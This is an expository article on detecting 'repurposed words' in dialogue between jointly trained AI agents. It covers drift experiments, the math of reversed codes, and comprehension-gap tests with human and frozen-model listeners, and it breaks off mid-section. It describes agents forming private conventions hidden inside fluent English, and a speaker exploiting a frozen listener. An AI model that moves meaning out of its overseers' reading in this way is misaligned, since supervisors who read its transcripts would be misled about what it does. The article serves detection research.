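# Diagnostic tests for repurposed word meanings in fluent agent dialogue

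## How a word can change its meaning while the sentence stays readable

Diagnostic tests for repurposed words check whether AI agents that write to each other in readable English still use words as an English reader would understand them. They may not if developers train two agents together and reward them only for finishing a task. That reward doesn't depend on using words in their usual senses, so the agents can give a word a new meaning while their sentences still read normally. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments between 2019 and 2021 with small neural networks in simple games. The problem matters more now because developers train large language models heavily on rewards for correct answers.

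One of the clearest early examples comes from translation. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) linked two translation programs. The first translated French picture captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had already been trained on ordinary translation. In further training, the first program received more reward when its English led the second to assign a higher probability to the correct German caption. In the basic version of the experiment, the reward did not depend on whether the English was good English.

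One of the resulting models began writing "punk" for "child". For a caption that a human translated as "a child sitting on a rock formation", the model sent "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second program produced a correct German caption containing "Kind", the German for "child". The model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions whose human English version contained "child". No training text linked the two words, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the agents had acquired the new sense during their joint training.

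Errors like "sitting sitting on on a broken" are easy to spot. It is harder to notice that one word has changed its meaning when the message is grammatical and every word in it is common. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, isolated this case in a strategy game by letting one agent choose only from the 500 most common instructions that human players had written, so that only the meanings of the instructions could drift.

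The speaker is the agent that sends a message, and the listener is the agent that acts on it. (Some papers call them sender and receiver, or instructor and executor.) The referent is the object, image, place or action that a word or message picks out. The literal meaning is what a competent English reader outside the pair would take the message to say. A repurposed word is an ordinary word that the pair uses and understands in a sense other than its literal meaning, such as "punk" in the translation chain. A private convention is any agreement on meaning that the trained pair shares and outsiders do not. It is a broader term than repurposed word, and can include a meaning added to a sentence that is literally true.

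The German-writing program was a joint listener, meaning it trained with the speaker and could adapt to the speaker's habits. A held-out listener is a person or model that had no part in training the speaker and only tests its messages.

### A game with two messages

The smallest setting in which a word can change its meaning is a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis used in 1969 to study how conventions arise. In the version that Jacob and colleagues analyse, the speaker sees a triangle or a square with equal probability and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The listener sees only the message and pushes a red or a blue button. Both agents win if the listener pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square.

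Two agents that use "red" and "blue" with their English meanings win every round, and so do two agents that swap the two words. When the speaker in the second pair sees a triangle, for which the red button is correct, it sends "push blue", and the listener presses red. The reward depends only on the shape and the button pressed.

The algebra is short. Let *p* be the probability that the speaker sends the literally correct message, and *q* the probability that the listener pushes the button that the message names. Then

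success rate = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The first term, *pq*, covers the rounds in which both agents follow English. The second, (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), covers those in which both depart from it and the two departures cancel. Exchanging the two meanings for both agents turns *p* into 1 − *p* and *q* into 1 − *q*, which swaps the terms and leaves the sum unchanged. A pair with *p* and *q* both at 0.9 wins 82% of its rounds, and so does a pair with both at 0.1. We therefore can't distinguish these pairs by their success rate, however many rounds we count.

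The problem grows with vocabulary size. If *n* words map one to one onto *n* referents, *n*! codes earn a perfect score, and English is one of them. With ten words, there are 3,628,800 such codes.

The argument requires only that the reward not depend on wording, and developers train current reasoning models on such rewards. These models write a long stretch of intermediate text before answering, and in the simplest scheme they earn 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Because a model reads its own intermediate text, it is in effect both speaker and listener. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this scheme sets no upper limit on how far the text can move from human language, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does. The proof doesn't predict how far a given model will drift, and Sullivan and Koller expect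 little drift where the model could already more or less do the task.

### How training arrives at the reversed code

The backwards code works as well as English, but that does not yet explain why agents that start out with some English would end up using it. Proposition 1 of Jacob and colleagues describes one way this can happen. The agents improve by gradient ascent, meaning each one repeatedly nudges its own probability in whichever direction raises the success rate. If the starting values of *p* and *q* sum to less than 1, the agents converge on the backwards code.

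To see why, take the slope of the success rate in each direction. For the speaker it is 2*q* − 1, and for the listener 2*p* − 1. Dropping a factor of 2, which affects only the speed, the two values change over time as

d*p*/d*t* = *q* − ½ and d*q*/d*t* = *p* − ½.

Each agent adapts to how the other currently uses words. The speaker benefits from using words in their ordinary English sense if the listener interprets them that way more than half the time. But if the speaker reverses the meanings of its words more than half the time, the listener benefits from interpreting them in reverse.

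Adding the equations shows that the quantity *p* + *q* − 1 grows in proportion to itself, like e^*t*, in whichever direction it started. Subtracting them shows that the difference between *p* and *q* shrinks away like e^−*t*. So the agents come to agree with each other, and the sign of *p* + *q* − 1 at the outset decides what they agree on. Above zero, both values climb to 1 and the pair speaks English. Below zero, both fall to 0. (At exactly zero, both drift to ½ and the pair is left guessing.)

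Suppose a speaker starts at 0.3 and a listener at 0.6. The listener is mostly right, since it pushes red six times in ten when told to, but the two values sum to 0.9. Solving the equations from these values gives the following course, with time in arbitrary units.

| Time | Speaker follows English (*p*) | Listener follows English (*q*) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
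| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 2.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At first the listener pulls the speaker towards English, from 0.30 to 0.33. The pull is weak because the listener is only 0.1 above the halfway mark while the speaker is 0.2 below it, and the listener is moving towards the reversed code twice as fast as the speaker is moving towards English. Once the listener falls below one half, the speaker has no reason to use English, and each agent then pushes the other further into the reversed code. With this speaker, only a listener that started above 0.7 would have stayed with English.

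The success rate in the last column never falls, so a developer who watched only that number would see a pair that began slightly below chance and learned the game perfectly.

This proof covers very simple agents. Each has a single adjustable number, and the set-up assumes that the two messages call for different responses. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this and leave richer agents to later work. If both agents start above one half, the sum exceeds 1 and they keep the English meanings, so the proposition does not by itself explain "punk", which appeared between two programs that had both learned ordinary translation first. The proposition does show that a listener with a sound initial grasp of English can lose it just by improving at the task. A second result in the same paper suggests a remedy. A listener that begins above one half keeps the English reading if it has to serve two speakers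 that start alike and whose games reward opposite buttons.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Researchers use "language drift" for any movement of trained agents away from human language. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, divide it into three kinds. Their agents played a game with cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. The speaker described one of two scenes, and the listener had to pick it out.

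Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. One speaker, trained further on reward with no constraint on its language, produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. In semantic drift, the literal meaning of a message stops matching what the message refers to. Another speaker sometimes used "tree" to mean the ground, in well-formed sentences such as "the tent is in the tree". Pragmatic drift is a difference between how a human interprets a message and the interpretation the speaker relies on.

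The usual fluency score is the log-probability that a language model trained on general text assigns to the message alone, without any accompanying picture, state or action. It can catch broken grammar, but "the tent is in the tree" scores well whether the tent is in a tree or on the ground. A true sentence also scores well when two agents have attached an extra meaning to it. Lee and colleagues make the same point with an invented case in which two agents, whose messages only have to sound like English, could use "democracy is a political system" to convey two elephants and a lion.

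Pragmatic drift is the least intuitive of the three, because the sentence can be both fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues studied it by restricting a speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture. In one round it chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a human listener could only guess, yet the joint listener chose correctly. The pair had evidently developed a private convention that gave the sentence something beyond its literal meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that it might have stood for a yellow hat, or even for the darker of the two images, but the game did not establish which meaning the pair used.

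The two-message game is an example of semantic drift, as are repurposed words in general. Semantic drift in this sense is the broader category, because it includes any message that does not fit its referent, even one that nobody understands, including the listener. A word counts as repurposed only if the listener understands it.

### Lies, vagueness, errors and jargon

A word counts as repurposed only if the listener understands its new meaning, which distinguishes it from several things that look similar in a transcript. A liar, for example, wants the listener to take the words literally and form a false belief. When a word is repurposed, the listener understands correctly, and only outsiders may be misled. A lie and a repurposed word can look identical on the page, so telling them apart in practice requires comparing messages with actions.

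Between two strangers, "Mike has a hat" would be merely vague, and the listener would have to guess what the speaker meant. The joint listener no longer needed to guess, so the sentence had taken on a more specific meaning for that listener.

Errors are hard to rule out. An error misleads the listener or leaves them dependent on the rest of the message, and it should not recur in a regular pattern, so the count of 15 in 35 matters more than the two "punk" captions that Lee and colleagues print. But the count covers only the speaker. The German-writing program could have reached "Kind" partly from the surrounding words, or because children are common in captions. Error is even harder to rule out in an example from Sullivan and Koller, where a small language model trained on school arithmetic conflates the price of a dog with the price of grooming it in its working. Sullivan and Koller treat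 this as a shift in what the terms refer to, but a single confusion in a model of that size could just as well be a blunder. Only repeated use with a consistent sense would settle the question.

Jargon also departs from everyday English, but its meanings belong to a community that anyone can consult. Sullivan and Koller cite "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" as an example of the style of Anthropic's Claude models, with the plain translation "Only owners can merge". They count such language as drift, and a reader from outside software may well find it opaque. But "land" is programmers' slang for getting a change accepted into shared code, and any programmer can explain it. When two agents give a word a private meaning, there is no wider community to ask.

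### People do it too

Pairs of people also form private conventions, usually to their advantage. The psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called these "conceptual pacts" in 1996, and Lazaridou and colleagues borrowed the term for the case of Mike's hat. *When conceptual pacts are broken*, a later study of how listeners understand such expressions, describes pacts as "temporary, flexible agreements to view an object in a particular way".

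Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, followed 83 pairs of people as they formed such agreements over a text chat. Both members of a pair saw the same twelve tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric pieces. One member knew which figure was the target and described it, and the other had to click on it. Each figure was the target six times. Descriptions got shorter over the game, as when "person raising their arms up like a choir singer" became "choir singer". Each pair's wording became more stable from one round to the next, but it also grew more different from other pairs' wording, so that several pairs ended up calling a certain figure "ghost" while others called it "angel" or "flying".

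An outsider would have had trouble following many of these exchanges by the last round. Hawkins and colleagues review older experiments in which the labels did not carry over when a new partner joined. Such labels are private conventions by the definition above, but nobody would say that the pairs had malfunctioned. Hawkins and colleagues point out that slang, technical terms and nicknames also vary from speaker to speaker, and that ordinary nouns and adjectives may too. People cope by adjusting to whoever they are talking to.

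The human cases differ from "punk" in two ways that matter for detection. A tangram has no standard name, so "ghost" supplied one, whereas "punk" replaced an adequate existing word for child. People also tend to negotiate meanings openly. In the first round of the tangram game, 75% of listeners wrote back at least once, often with a question, compared with only 4% in the last round. Someone who read the chat from the beginning could see how the labels developed. When two programs adjust to each other through training, the changes occur in their parameters, and the transcript may contain only the resulting word.

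*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of research on agents that learn to communicate, compares language change in agents to language change in humans, since both involve speakers who adapt to each other and settle on conventions. Researchers still mostly treat the change in agents as a defect, because they want agents that people can understand. There can be a trade-off between making a vocabulary human-like overall and keeping the human meanings of its words. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), artificial agents first learned human word use and then adapted it through reinforcement learning. The second stage helped give their vocabulary human-like overall properties, but in every condition it also moved the typical referents of their words sharply away from the human ones.

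A shifted meaning is a fault only relative to someone who needs to understand it, and those who do, even the two partners, may not always interpret it the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had pairs of simple agents invent signals for a game with two states and two actions, in which the speaker never saw what the listener did. Across 1,000 repetitions, the pairs learned to win every round. In about 40% of the repetitions, the speaker would always have chosen the same action as the listener if it had received the signal. In another 40%, it would never have done so, which means the partners coordinated perfectly while reading the signals in opposite ways.

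Other agents can serve as the standard instead. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes certifying a term if agents that face the same events disagree about it no more than a set amount, and repeating the check later in case meanings have changed. This suits an engineer who wants a group of agents to stay coordinated, but it would also certify "push red" in a group where every agent takes it to mean the blue button. A person supervising that group from its transcripts would be wrong about every move. Another copy of the same model can't serve as a neutral reader either, since Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs from one starting model drifted in different directions when the task was new to it. The result of any test for repurposed words can therefore be interpreted only if the test specifies whose understanding is the baseline.

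## Testing messages on people who took no part in the training

For anyone who supervises agents by reading their messages, the natural baseline is an ordinary reader of English. A test with human listeners measures how much better the joint listener understands the agents' messages than such a reader does. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the speaker, so that further training cannot change how it uses words.
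2. Have it play new rounds with its joint listener, and record each message, the correct answer and the listener's choice.
3. Show the messages to people who have never dealt with this pair, give them the options that the joint listener had, and ask them to choose.
4. Subtract the people's success rate from the joint listener's success rate on the same messages.

The comprehension gap is the difference between the joint listener's score and people's score. Both must choose from the same set of options, because a guess is right half the time with two pictures but only about 8% of the time with twelve. The joint listener's score matters as much as people's because if both fail, the message was probably just vague or wrong.

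### The image game

Lazaridou and colleagues ran this test on their game with cartoon scenes of Mike and Jenny. They made 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult pairs from images set aside for testing. The pictures in a difficult pair resemble each other more, so a loose description is less likely to be enough. In a trial with 50 rounds per condition, people who were given a random human-written caption of the target chose the right picture in 92% of easy rounds and 81% of difficult ones. When a human speaker saw both pictures and chose the most useful caption, the figures were 100% and 97%.

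For the main test, Lazaridou and colleagues used the difficult pairs and collected 400 human judgements per speaker. An annotator who reads many messages from one speaker may start to learn its habits, and would then no longer be a proper outsider. The researchers therefore put similar speakers into three groups, held a separate session for each group, and mixed the speakers' messages within each session.

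The speakers differed in how much the reward could change their language. One learned an emergent code from reward alone, using 100 symbols with no English meaning. A captioner learned only from human-written captions. A multi-task speaker learned from captions and reward at the same time. Two "rerankers" left the captioner unchanged, drew 20 captions from it, and learned from reward which one to send. The product-of-experts reranker matched each caption against a combined representation of both pictures. The noisy-channel reranker compared each caption with each picture separately, in effect predicting which picture a listener would pick. For comparison, one simple program sent a random human-written caption, and another sent the human-written caption that shared the fewest words with the other picture's captions.

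| Speaker | Joint listener | People | Comprehension gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent code | 0.98 | 0.50 | +0.48 |
| Multi-task speaker | 0.94 | 0.71 | +0.23 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.92 | 0.81 | +0.11 |
| Captioner, no reward | 0.77 | 0.78 | −0.01 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.86 | −0.03 |
| Human captions, random | 0.74 | 0.81 | −0.07 |
| Human captions, least overlap | 0.73 | 0.87 | −0.14 |

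The emergent code has the largest gap, with people at chance, but it contains no ordinary words that the agents could have repurposed, so the multi-task speaker is more relevant here. Its joint listener did far better than the captioner's (0.94 against 0.77), while people did somewhat worse with its messages (0.71 against 0.78). The pair's gains from the reward did not help people. Changed meanings may not explain the whole gap, however, because some messages were garbled ("mike is jenny on the the tent"). The captioner and the multi-task speaker also belonged to different annotation sessions, so differences between annotators could account for part of the drop in human success.

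People did slightly better than the joint listener on messages from the noisy-channel reranker. Their success rate was 0.86 with the reranker, compared with 0.78 with the captioner, so training on reward does not always make messages harder for outsiders to understand.

### A speaker that could only tell the truth

The product-of-experts reranker had a gap of 0.11 even though the program that wrote its sentences was never trained on the reward. But that program made mistakes, and the reranker could learn to exploit them. One sentence it chose was "The tent is in the tree." Lazaridou and colleagues prevented this in a further experiment. The speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, up to five per picture, so every message was fluent English and true of the target.

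The experiment had three training setups, each with a joint listener. In the first, the speaker learned only how to choose a caption. The joint listener succeeded in 88% of rounds and people in 92%, a gap of −0.04 (joint listener minus people). In the second, training could also change the network that processed pictures for the speaker. The joint listener succeeded in 92% of rounds and people in 90%, a gap of +0.02. In the third, training could change the picture networks of both agents. The joint listener succeeded in 96% of rounds and people in 88%, a gap of +0.08.

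Neither bad grammar nor false statements can explain this. The agents could still choose which caption to send, and "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, shows how a choice among true sentences can carry a message. Suppose the speaker tends to send the hat caption when the target is the darker picture, one of the possibilities Lazaridou and colleagues mention. A listener that trains with this speaker earns more reward if it picks the darker picture whenever it receives that caption. The speaker then has an incentive to send the hat caption more consistently for dark targets. The caption remains true, but it also gives the listener one bit of information, which is enough to choose between two pictures.

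One round with this caption is weak evidence of a private convention, since a listener without one would have picked correctly half the time. The case for a convention depends on success rates over many rounds.

### How precise the gap is

Lazaridou and colleagues give no margin of error for the gap of 0.08. The estimate that follows is not from their paper. It assumes 400 human judgements for each version, as for the other speakers, and 1,000 rounds for the joint listener, all independent.

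The standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* rounds is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That gives 0.016 for the people's 0.88 and 0.006 for the joint listener's 0.96. The two errors combine to

√(0.016² + 0.006²) ≈ 0.017.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, so the gap lies between roughly 0.05 and 0.11. The gap is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance in which rounds were chosen. By the same method, the middle version's gap of 0.02 could easily be zero. The 95% interval for the change from −0.04 to +0.08 is about 0.07 to 0.17.

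People's success fell from 0.92 to 0.88 with the third speaker, but that drop is a little under two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The joint listener's rise from 0.88 to 0.96 is more than six standard errors. The safer conclusion is that the joint listener gained a good deal from something that did not help people.

These intervals leave out variation between training runs, which could be larger than the other sources of error. Two runs with the same settings can produce different conventions, or one may produce none. To measure how much the gap varies between runs, researchers would have to train each version several times and test every resulting speaker on people.

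### Negative gaps and the controls they call for

A negative gap means that people understood the messages better than the joint listener did, even though only the joint listener had a chance to learn the speaker's habits. People are better at English than the joint listener, a small network trained only for this game, which misunderstood plain descriptions that any adult would follow. The comprehension gap is roughly what the joint listener gains from private conventions minus what it loses by understanding English less well than people do. The gap can therefore be near zero even when there is a private convention, if the convention's benefit happens to offset that loss.

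Human-written messages give an idea of that weakness. The two programs that sent human captions had nothing to learn and could not adapt to anyone, yet their gaps were −0.07 and −0.14, so even a gap of +0.02 looks suspicious. We can't correct every other gap by adding 0.07 or 0.14, because these two figures differ by a factor of two depending on how the program picked its captions. Comparing versions of one speaker that send the same kind of message to the same kind of listener is safer, because most of the listener's weakness cancels out. The change from −0.04 to +0.08 is therefore more informative than the 0.08 alone.

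The cancellation is imperfect in the third version, because training could also change the network that processed the pictures for the listener. A listener with better vision will also match plain English descriptions to pictures more accurately, which would widen the gap without any private convention. The second version avoids this problem because only the speaker's picture network changed, and the gap still moved from −0.04 to +0.02, about two and a half standard errors on the same assumptions. Better vision also can't explain a correct choice based on a sentence that fits both pictures equally well. A direct check would be to give the third listener randomly chosen human captions. If its success rate rose with those captions too, at least part of the 0.08 would come from better vision.

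The speaker before reward training, the captioner, is a second useful control. Its gap of −0.01 shows that the multi-task speaker's gap of 0.23 did not come from the pictures, from a general difficulty with machine-written captions, or from people being bad at the game.

The third control is to use fresh annotators, because people adapt quickly. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025), people played 20-round games with a model that described photographs. Each of four photographs was the target five times, and the screen revealed the right answer after every guess. Over the game, the model's messages became 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. The researchers had trained the model to form such conventions. In a test for repurposed words, annotators who learned in the same way would shrink the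 gap and make a private code look like plain English. They should therefore see only a few messages from each speaker, and should not learn whether they chose correctly until they have finished.

### Asking whether a transcript makes sense

People are not very good at noticing when something is wrong in their own conversations, so showing them a transcript and asking whether anything seems wrong would be simpler but may be less reliable. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students chat by text message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Four times during the chat, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected each student to someone from another pair, who was discussing a cartoon of different people. Afterwards the students had to say whether their conversation had been crossed with another, and earned $3 for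 a correct answer. Between 27% and 42% had not noticed, depending on the task and on which participants the analysis excluded.

When Galantucci and Roberts repeated the two versions of the experiment without crossing any conversations, four of ten students in one version and two of ten in the other still said that their conversation had been crossed. Some of the correct answers in the main experiment were therefore probably guesses.

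*(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016) used planted messages because the crossings varied in how disruptive they were. In one version, the partner appeared to say that Oprah was one of the six people in the picture, when she was not. In another, the partner appeared to be the wrong gender, although the two had met before the chat. Of the 68 participants whose answers the researchers considered reliable, 26 missed the planted message.

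These participants were busy talking, whereas someone who audits AI agents reads to find problems. Galantucci and Roberts also tested this kind of reader by explaining the study to four judges and asking them to pick out the crossed transcripts. The judges misclassified only one of 20 transcripts in the first experiment and four of 20 in the second, so readers who know what to look for can detect incoherence quite well.

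Repurposed words don't always make a dialogue incoherent. The judges had clues such as the sudden mention of a famous person who was not in the cartoon. "Push blue" followed by a successful move gives no such clue, and neither does "Mike has a hat", even to a reader who can see the picture. Readers who have to choose a picture or press a button must commit to an interpretation, and we can compare their choice with the correct answer whether or not they felt any doubt.

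People can judge a machine dialogue perfectly grammatical and still fail to identify the object it is about. Testoni and Bernardi (2022), in *Garbage In, Flowers Out*, used a guessing game in which one program asks yes-or-no questions about a photograph and another answers, until the first can identify a target object. Four annotators read 280 of these dialogues and rated every one perfectly grammatical. But when they had to pick the target from at most five objects, they succeeded in only 66% of the dialogues from a program trained on human games, and in 71% of those from a program trained on an equal mix of human and machine games.

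Testoni and Bernardi conclude that the mixed training caused no language drift. Their result supports the narrower claim that it did not make the dialogues noticeably harder for people, since the difference between 66% and 71% was not statistically significant. People may also have failed because the answering program was right only about 80% of the time, or because some dialogues lacked the question that mattered. We could attribute the failures to private meanings only if we knew that the program's own guesser succeeded on the dialogues where people failed, and Testoni and Bernardi do not report that comparison.

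### Overhearers

Psychologists used much the same design on human pairs decades earlier. In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark compared people who took part in a conversation with people who only listened to it. The partners matched figures over several rounds and developed short names for them. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) recount in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* that overhearers did worse than the partners, and that those who started listening in the third round did worse than those who heard the whole game. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on how dialogue partners establish understanding, summarises Schober and Clark's explanation that partners build their understanding together, while overhearers receive only the result.

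Boyce and colleagues ran a modern version of this test with written chats about twelve tangrams, the abstract figures from the human naming games. Outsiders who read the messages for a single figure picked the right one 62% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The original partners did better than the outsiders. Boyce and colleagues conclude that the names people invent usually draw on associations that other people share, so even an odd nickname gives a stranger some help. Outsiders had the most trouble with names that differed most from those other groups used.

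In another experiment, Boyce and colleagues selected ten games with especially idiosyncratic names. Some outsiders read a game's messages in their original order, and others read them shuffled. Reading in order roughly doubled the odds of a correct choice. Having been in the original group raised the odds about fourfold, although the original players may also have tried harder. People in both conditions improved as they went along, which is another reason to use fresh annotators.

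Researchers testing AI agents have to decide how much of the message history to show people. Showing isolated messages tests whether a stranger can understand a given sentence, while showing the full transcript in order tests whether an attentive supervisor could have learned the convention by following along. A word that people understand only after reading the transcript is private in a milder sense, like a nickname among friends.

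Boyce and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which pairs of people tried to conceal their meaning, but overhearers could often still identify what they were talking about. Two programs that adapt to each other don't have to rely on associations that people share. For example, they might use the brightness of an image as a cue, which a human reader would have little reason to consider. A convention between programs could therefore, in principle, leave outsiders' guesses closer to chance than human nicknames do.

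### Human listeners for language models

Researchers have recently tested messages from much larger models on people, though mostly to find out whether the messages were useful. In an experiment by Vaduguru and colleagues, the speaker was a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained in simulated games with another model as its listener. The listener did not keep adapting to the speaker during this training, and people could follow the shorthand the speaker later developed.

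*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) trained a model to describe an object in a photograph so that a listener could find it. During training, the listener was a separate model that predicted where a person would look after each word. Human listeners found the right object 80.0% of the time after training, compared with 75.2% before, while the average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0. With models trained using listeners that did not predict gaze, people found the right object up to 86% of the time, but the descriptions grew to as many as 24.4 words on average.

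These results suggest that training on a listener's success need not make language opaque. They don't exclude private conventions, because human success can rise while the model listener's success rises faster. With the 2020 product-of-experts reranker, for example, people did slightly better than with the captioner (0.81 against 0.78), while the reranker's joint listener improved from 0.77 to 0.92. Wright and Suhr's listener was fixed while the speaker trained, so the two could not adapt to each other, but a speaker can still learn to exploit a fixed listener's quirks.

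Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, compared people with a model on the same task. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, described one of ten invented flags, and either a second copy of GPT-4o or one of 15 human participants had to pick it out. With plain English descriptions of up to five words, the second copy succeeded 97% of the time and people 85%. In another condition, Carmeli and colleagues told the GPT-4o describing the flag to invent a concise language and use a single word. Without a key to that language, the second copy still succeeded 71% of the time and people 43%.

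GPT-4o thus outscored the people by 0.12 in plain English and by 0.28 in the invented language. The second figure alone overstates how much the invented language hid from people, because GPT-4o was already better at the task in plain English. The remaining 0.16 suggests that a copy of the speaker can guess at its coinages in ways that people can't. The comparison is rough, since the messages also differed in length and only 15 people took part. The models were not trained together, and the speaker mostly coined new words such as "Trianglora", which a reader would notice at once. The test with human listeners is most needed for messages in which every word looks familiar.

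## Testing messages on frozen listener models and grounding models

Human listeners cost money and start to learn a speaker's habits after a few messages. A frozen model, whose parameters no longer change, can process a million messages without learning from them, so researchers often use one as the held-out listener. They train a model on ordinary descriptions, freeze it, and use it either to pick the referent or to score how well a message fits the referent. The results apply to people only to the extent that the model interprets English as they do.

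### Picking a referent and scoring one

A frozen listener chooses among several candidates. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, use a typical design. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another turns the message into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a match score *s*(*i*, *m*) for picture *i* and message *m*. The listener picks picture *t* with probability

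P(*t* | *m*) = exp *s*(*t*, *m*) / Σ exp *s*(*i*, *m*),

where the sum runs over all the pictures on offer.

If three pictures have match scores of 2, 1 and 0, the listener gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A frozen listener therefore measures whether a message fits the target better than it fits the other pictures, even if it fits none of them well.

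A grounding model scores the fit between a text and one picture, state or action. Lazaridou and colleagues used a captioning model, which gives the probability of each word *w* in light of the picture and the words before it. The score of a whole message is

log *p*(*m* | *i*) = Σ log *p*(*w*ₖ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ₋₁, *i*).

Lee and colleagues instead used a matching model, trained on photographs and captions to score a caption higher with its own photograph than with others. They write its output as log *p*(*i* | *m*), the log-probability of the picture given the message.

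The two kinds of model detect different faults. "Mike has a hat" was true of both pictures in its round, so a grounding model should score it well, while a frozen listener could only choose between them at chance. "The tent is in the tree" may still lead a frozen listener to the right picture if no other picture has a tent, but a good grounding model should give it a low score because it misdescribes the picture.

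In the cartoon game, the grounding score poorly predicted what people would understand. It ranked the noisy-channel reranker (−8.59 on average) below the captioner (−7.72), although people understood the reranker better. It did rank the multi-task speaker, whose messages were garbled, far lower (−19.67). Lazaridou and colleagues found no significant relationship between a message's score and whether people understood it for any of nine speakers. One likely reason is that the score ignores the other picture, so a true sentence that doesn't help tell the pictures apart scores well. The score also falls when a message describes the picture correctly in unusual words.

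### The translation game

The translation game shows what a grounding model adds to a fluency check. Lee and colleagues first trained two programs on translated TED talks, one to translate French to English and the other to translate English to German. They then linked the programs and trained them further on the French and German captions of 30,000 photographs. They held back the English captions to measure how far the messages passed between the programs had moved from English.

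The first program's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption. The second learned to produce that caption from whatever English it received. The messages tended to grow long and repetitive, so the researchers capped each one at the length of its French source.

Both translations have BLEU scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The language model in the last two rows was trained on Wikipedia text.

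| Training in the game | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second program only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both programs, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language model and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Joint training on the task reward raised the German score by about 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. Training only the second program, with the English left unchanged, brought the German score to 22.37, so most of the German gain did not require drift, and letting the English change added only about 2 points. Both scores were higher when the researchers held the messages closer to English, which suggests that the drifted English was not an especially good code.

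The language-model constraint added a second term to the first program's reward:

reward = log *p*(German caption | message) + β log *p*(message).

The last term is the fluency score, and β sets its weight. The grounding constraint added a term for how well the message matched the photograph. With only the language-model constraint, the messages were slightly more probable as English than with both constraints, but they kept less of the French captions' content. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the speaker with both constraints kept "black", while the speaker with only the language-model constraint wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", and the German translation also lacked the colour.

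Word counts show the same pattern. On the TED talks, Lee and colleagues checked how often a word in the human English version also appeared in the program's English. For adjectives, the rate was 32% with the task reward alone, 21% with the language model added and 33% with both constraints. For verbs, it was 17%, 18% and 26%. A speaker can score well under a language model by leaving out details, because a short, bland sentence is more probable than a specific one.

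The advantage of grounding is modest. Each score is an average over three training runs, and the 2-point gain in English is not much larger than the variation between runs. But grounding also raised the English score by a little over 1 point with each of three other language models. Words with new senses, such as "punk", still appeared occasionally with the language model alone, but the researchers saw none with both constraints.

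BLEU by itself can't show that a word has changed its meaning, because the score also drops when a program writes "kid" for "child". It also requires a human translation for comparison, while a grounding model requires only the picture. However, grounding was a training reward in this experiment, so the speakers had already learned to score well on that particular model.

The same score can work as a test if the matching model had no part in training the speaker. The tester gives the model each message with the correct photograph and a set of others, and records how often the correct one gets the highest score. The tester does the same with human captions and with the speaker's messages from before joint training, for comparison. If the rate falls while the German translations stay as good or improve, the partner is getting information that is no longer in the literal meaning of the English.

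A single caption may not reveal that a word has been repurposed. If the caption describes a child on a rock, for example, the word "rock" may be enough to identify the photograph, whatever the speaker calls the child. The tester therefore needs to average over many messages that contain the suspect word, preferably choosing the other photographs so that they differ from the target only in what that word should describe.

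### Listeners that are confident about unfamiliar text

A speaker can still exploit a frozen listener. Wang and colleagues trained listeners on a game with three computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes and simple captions such as "red square". Each listener found the target picture in at least 92% of rounds. The researchers then froze the listeners and trained a speaker to maximise the probability that one of them assigned to the target. They held out other listeners, which were trained on separate data.

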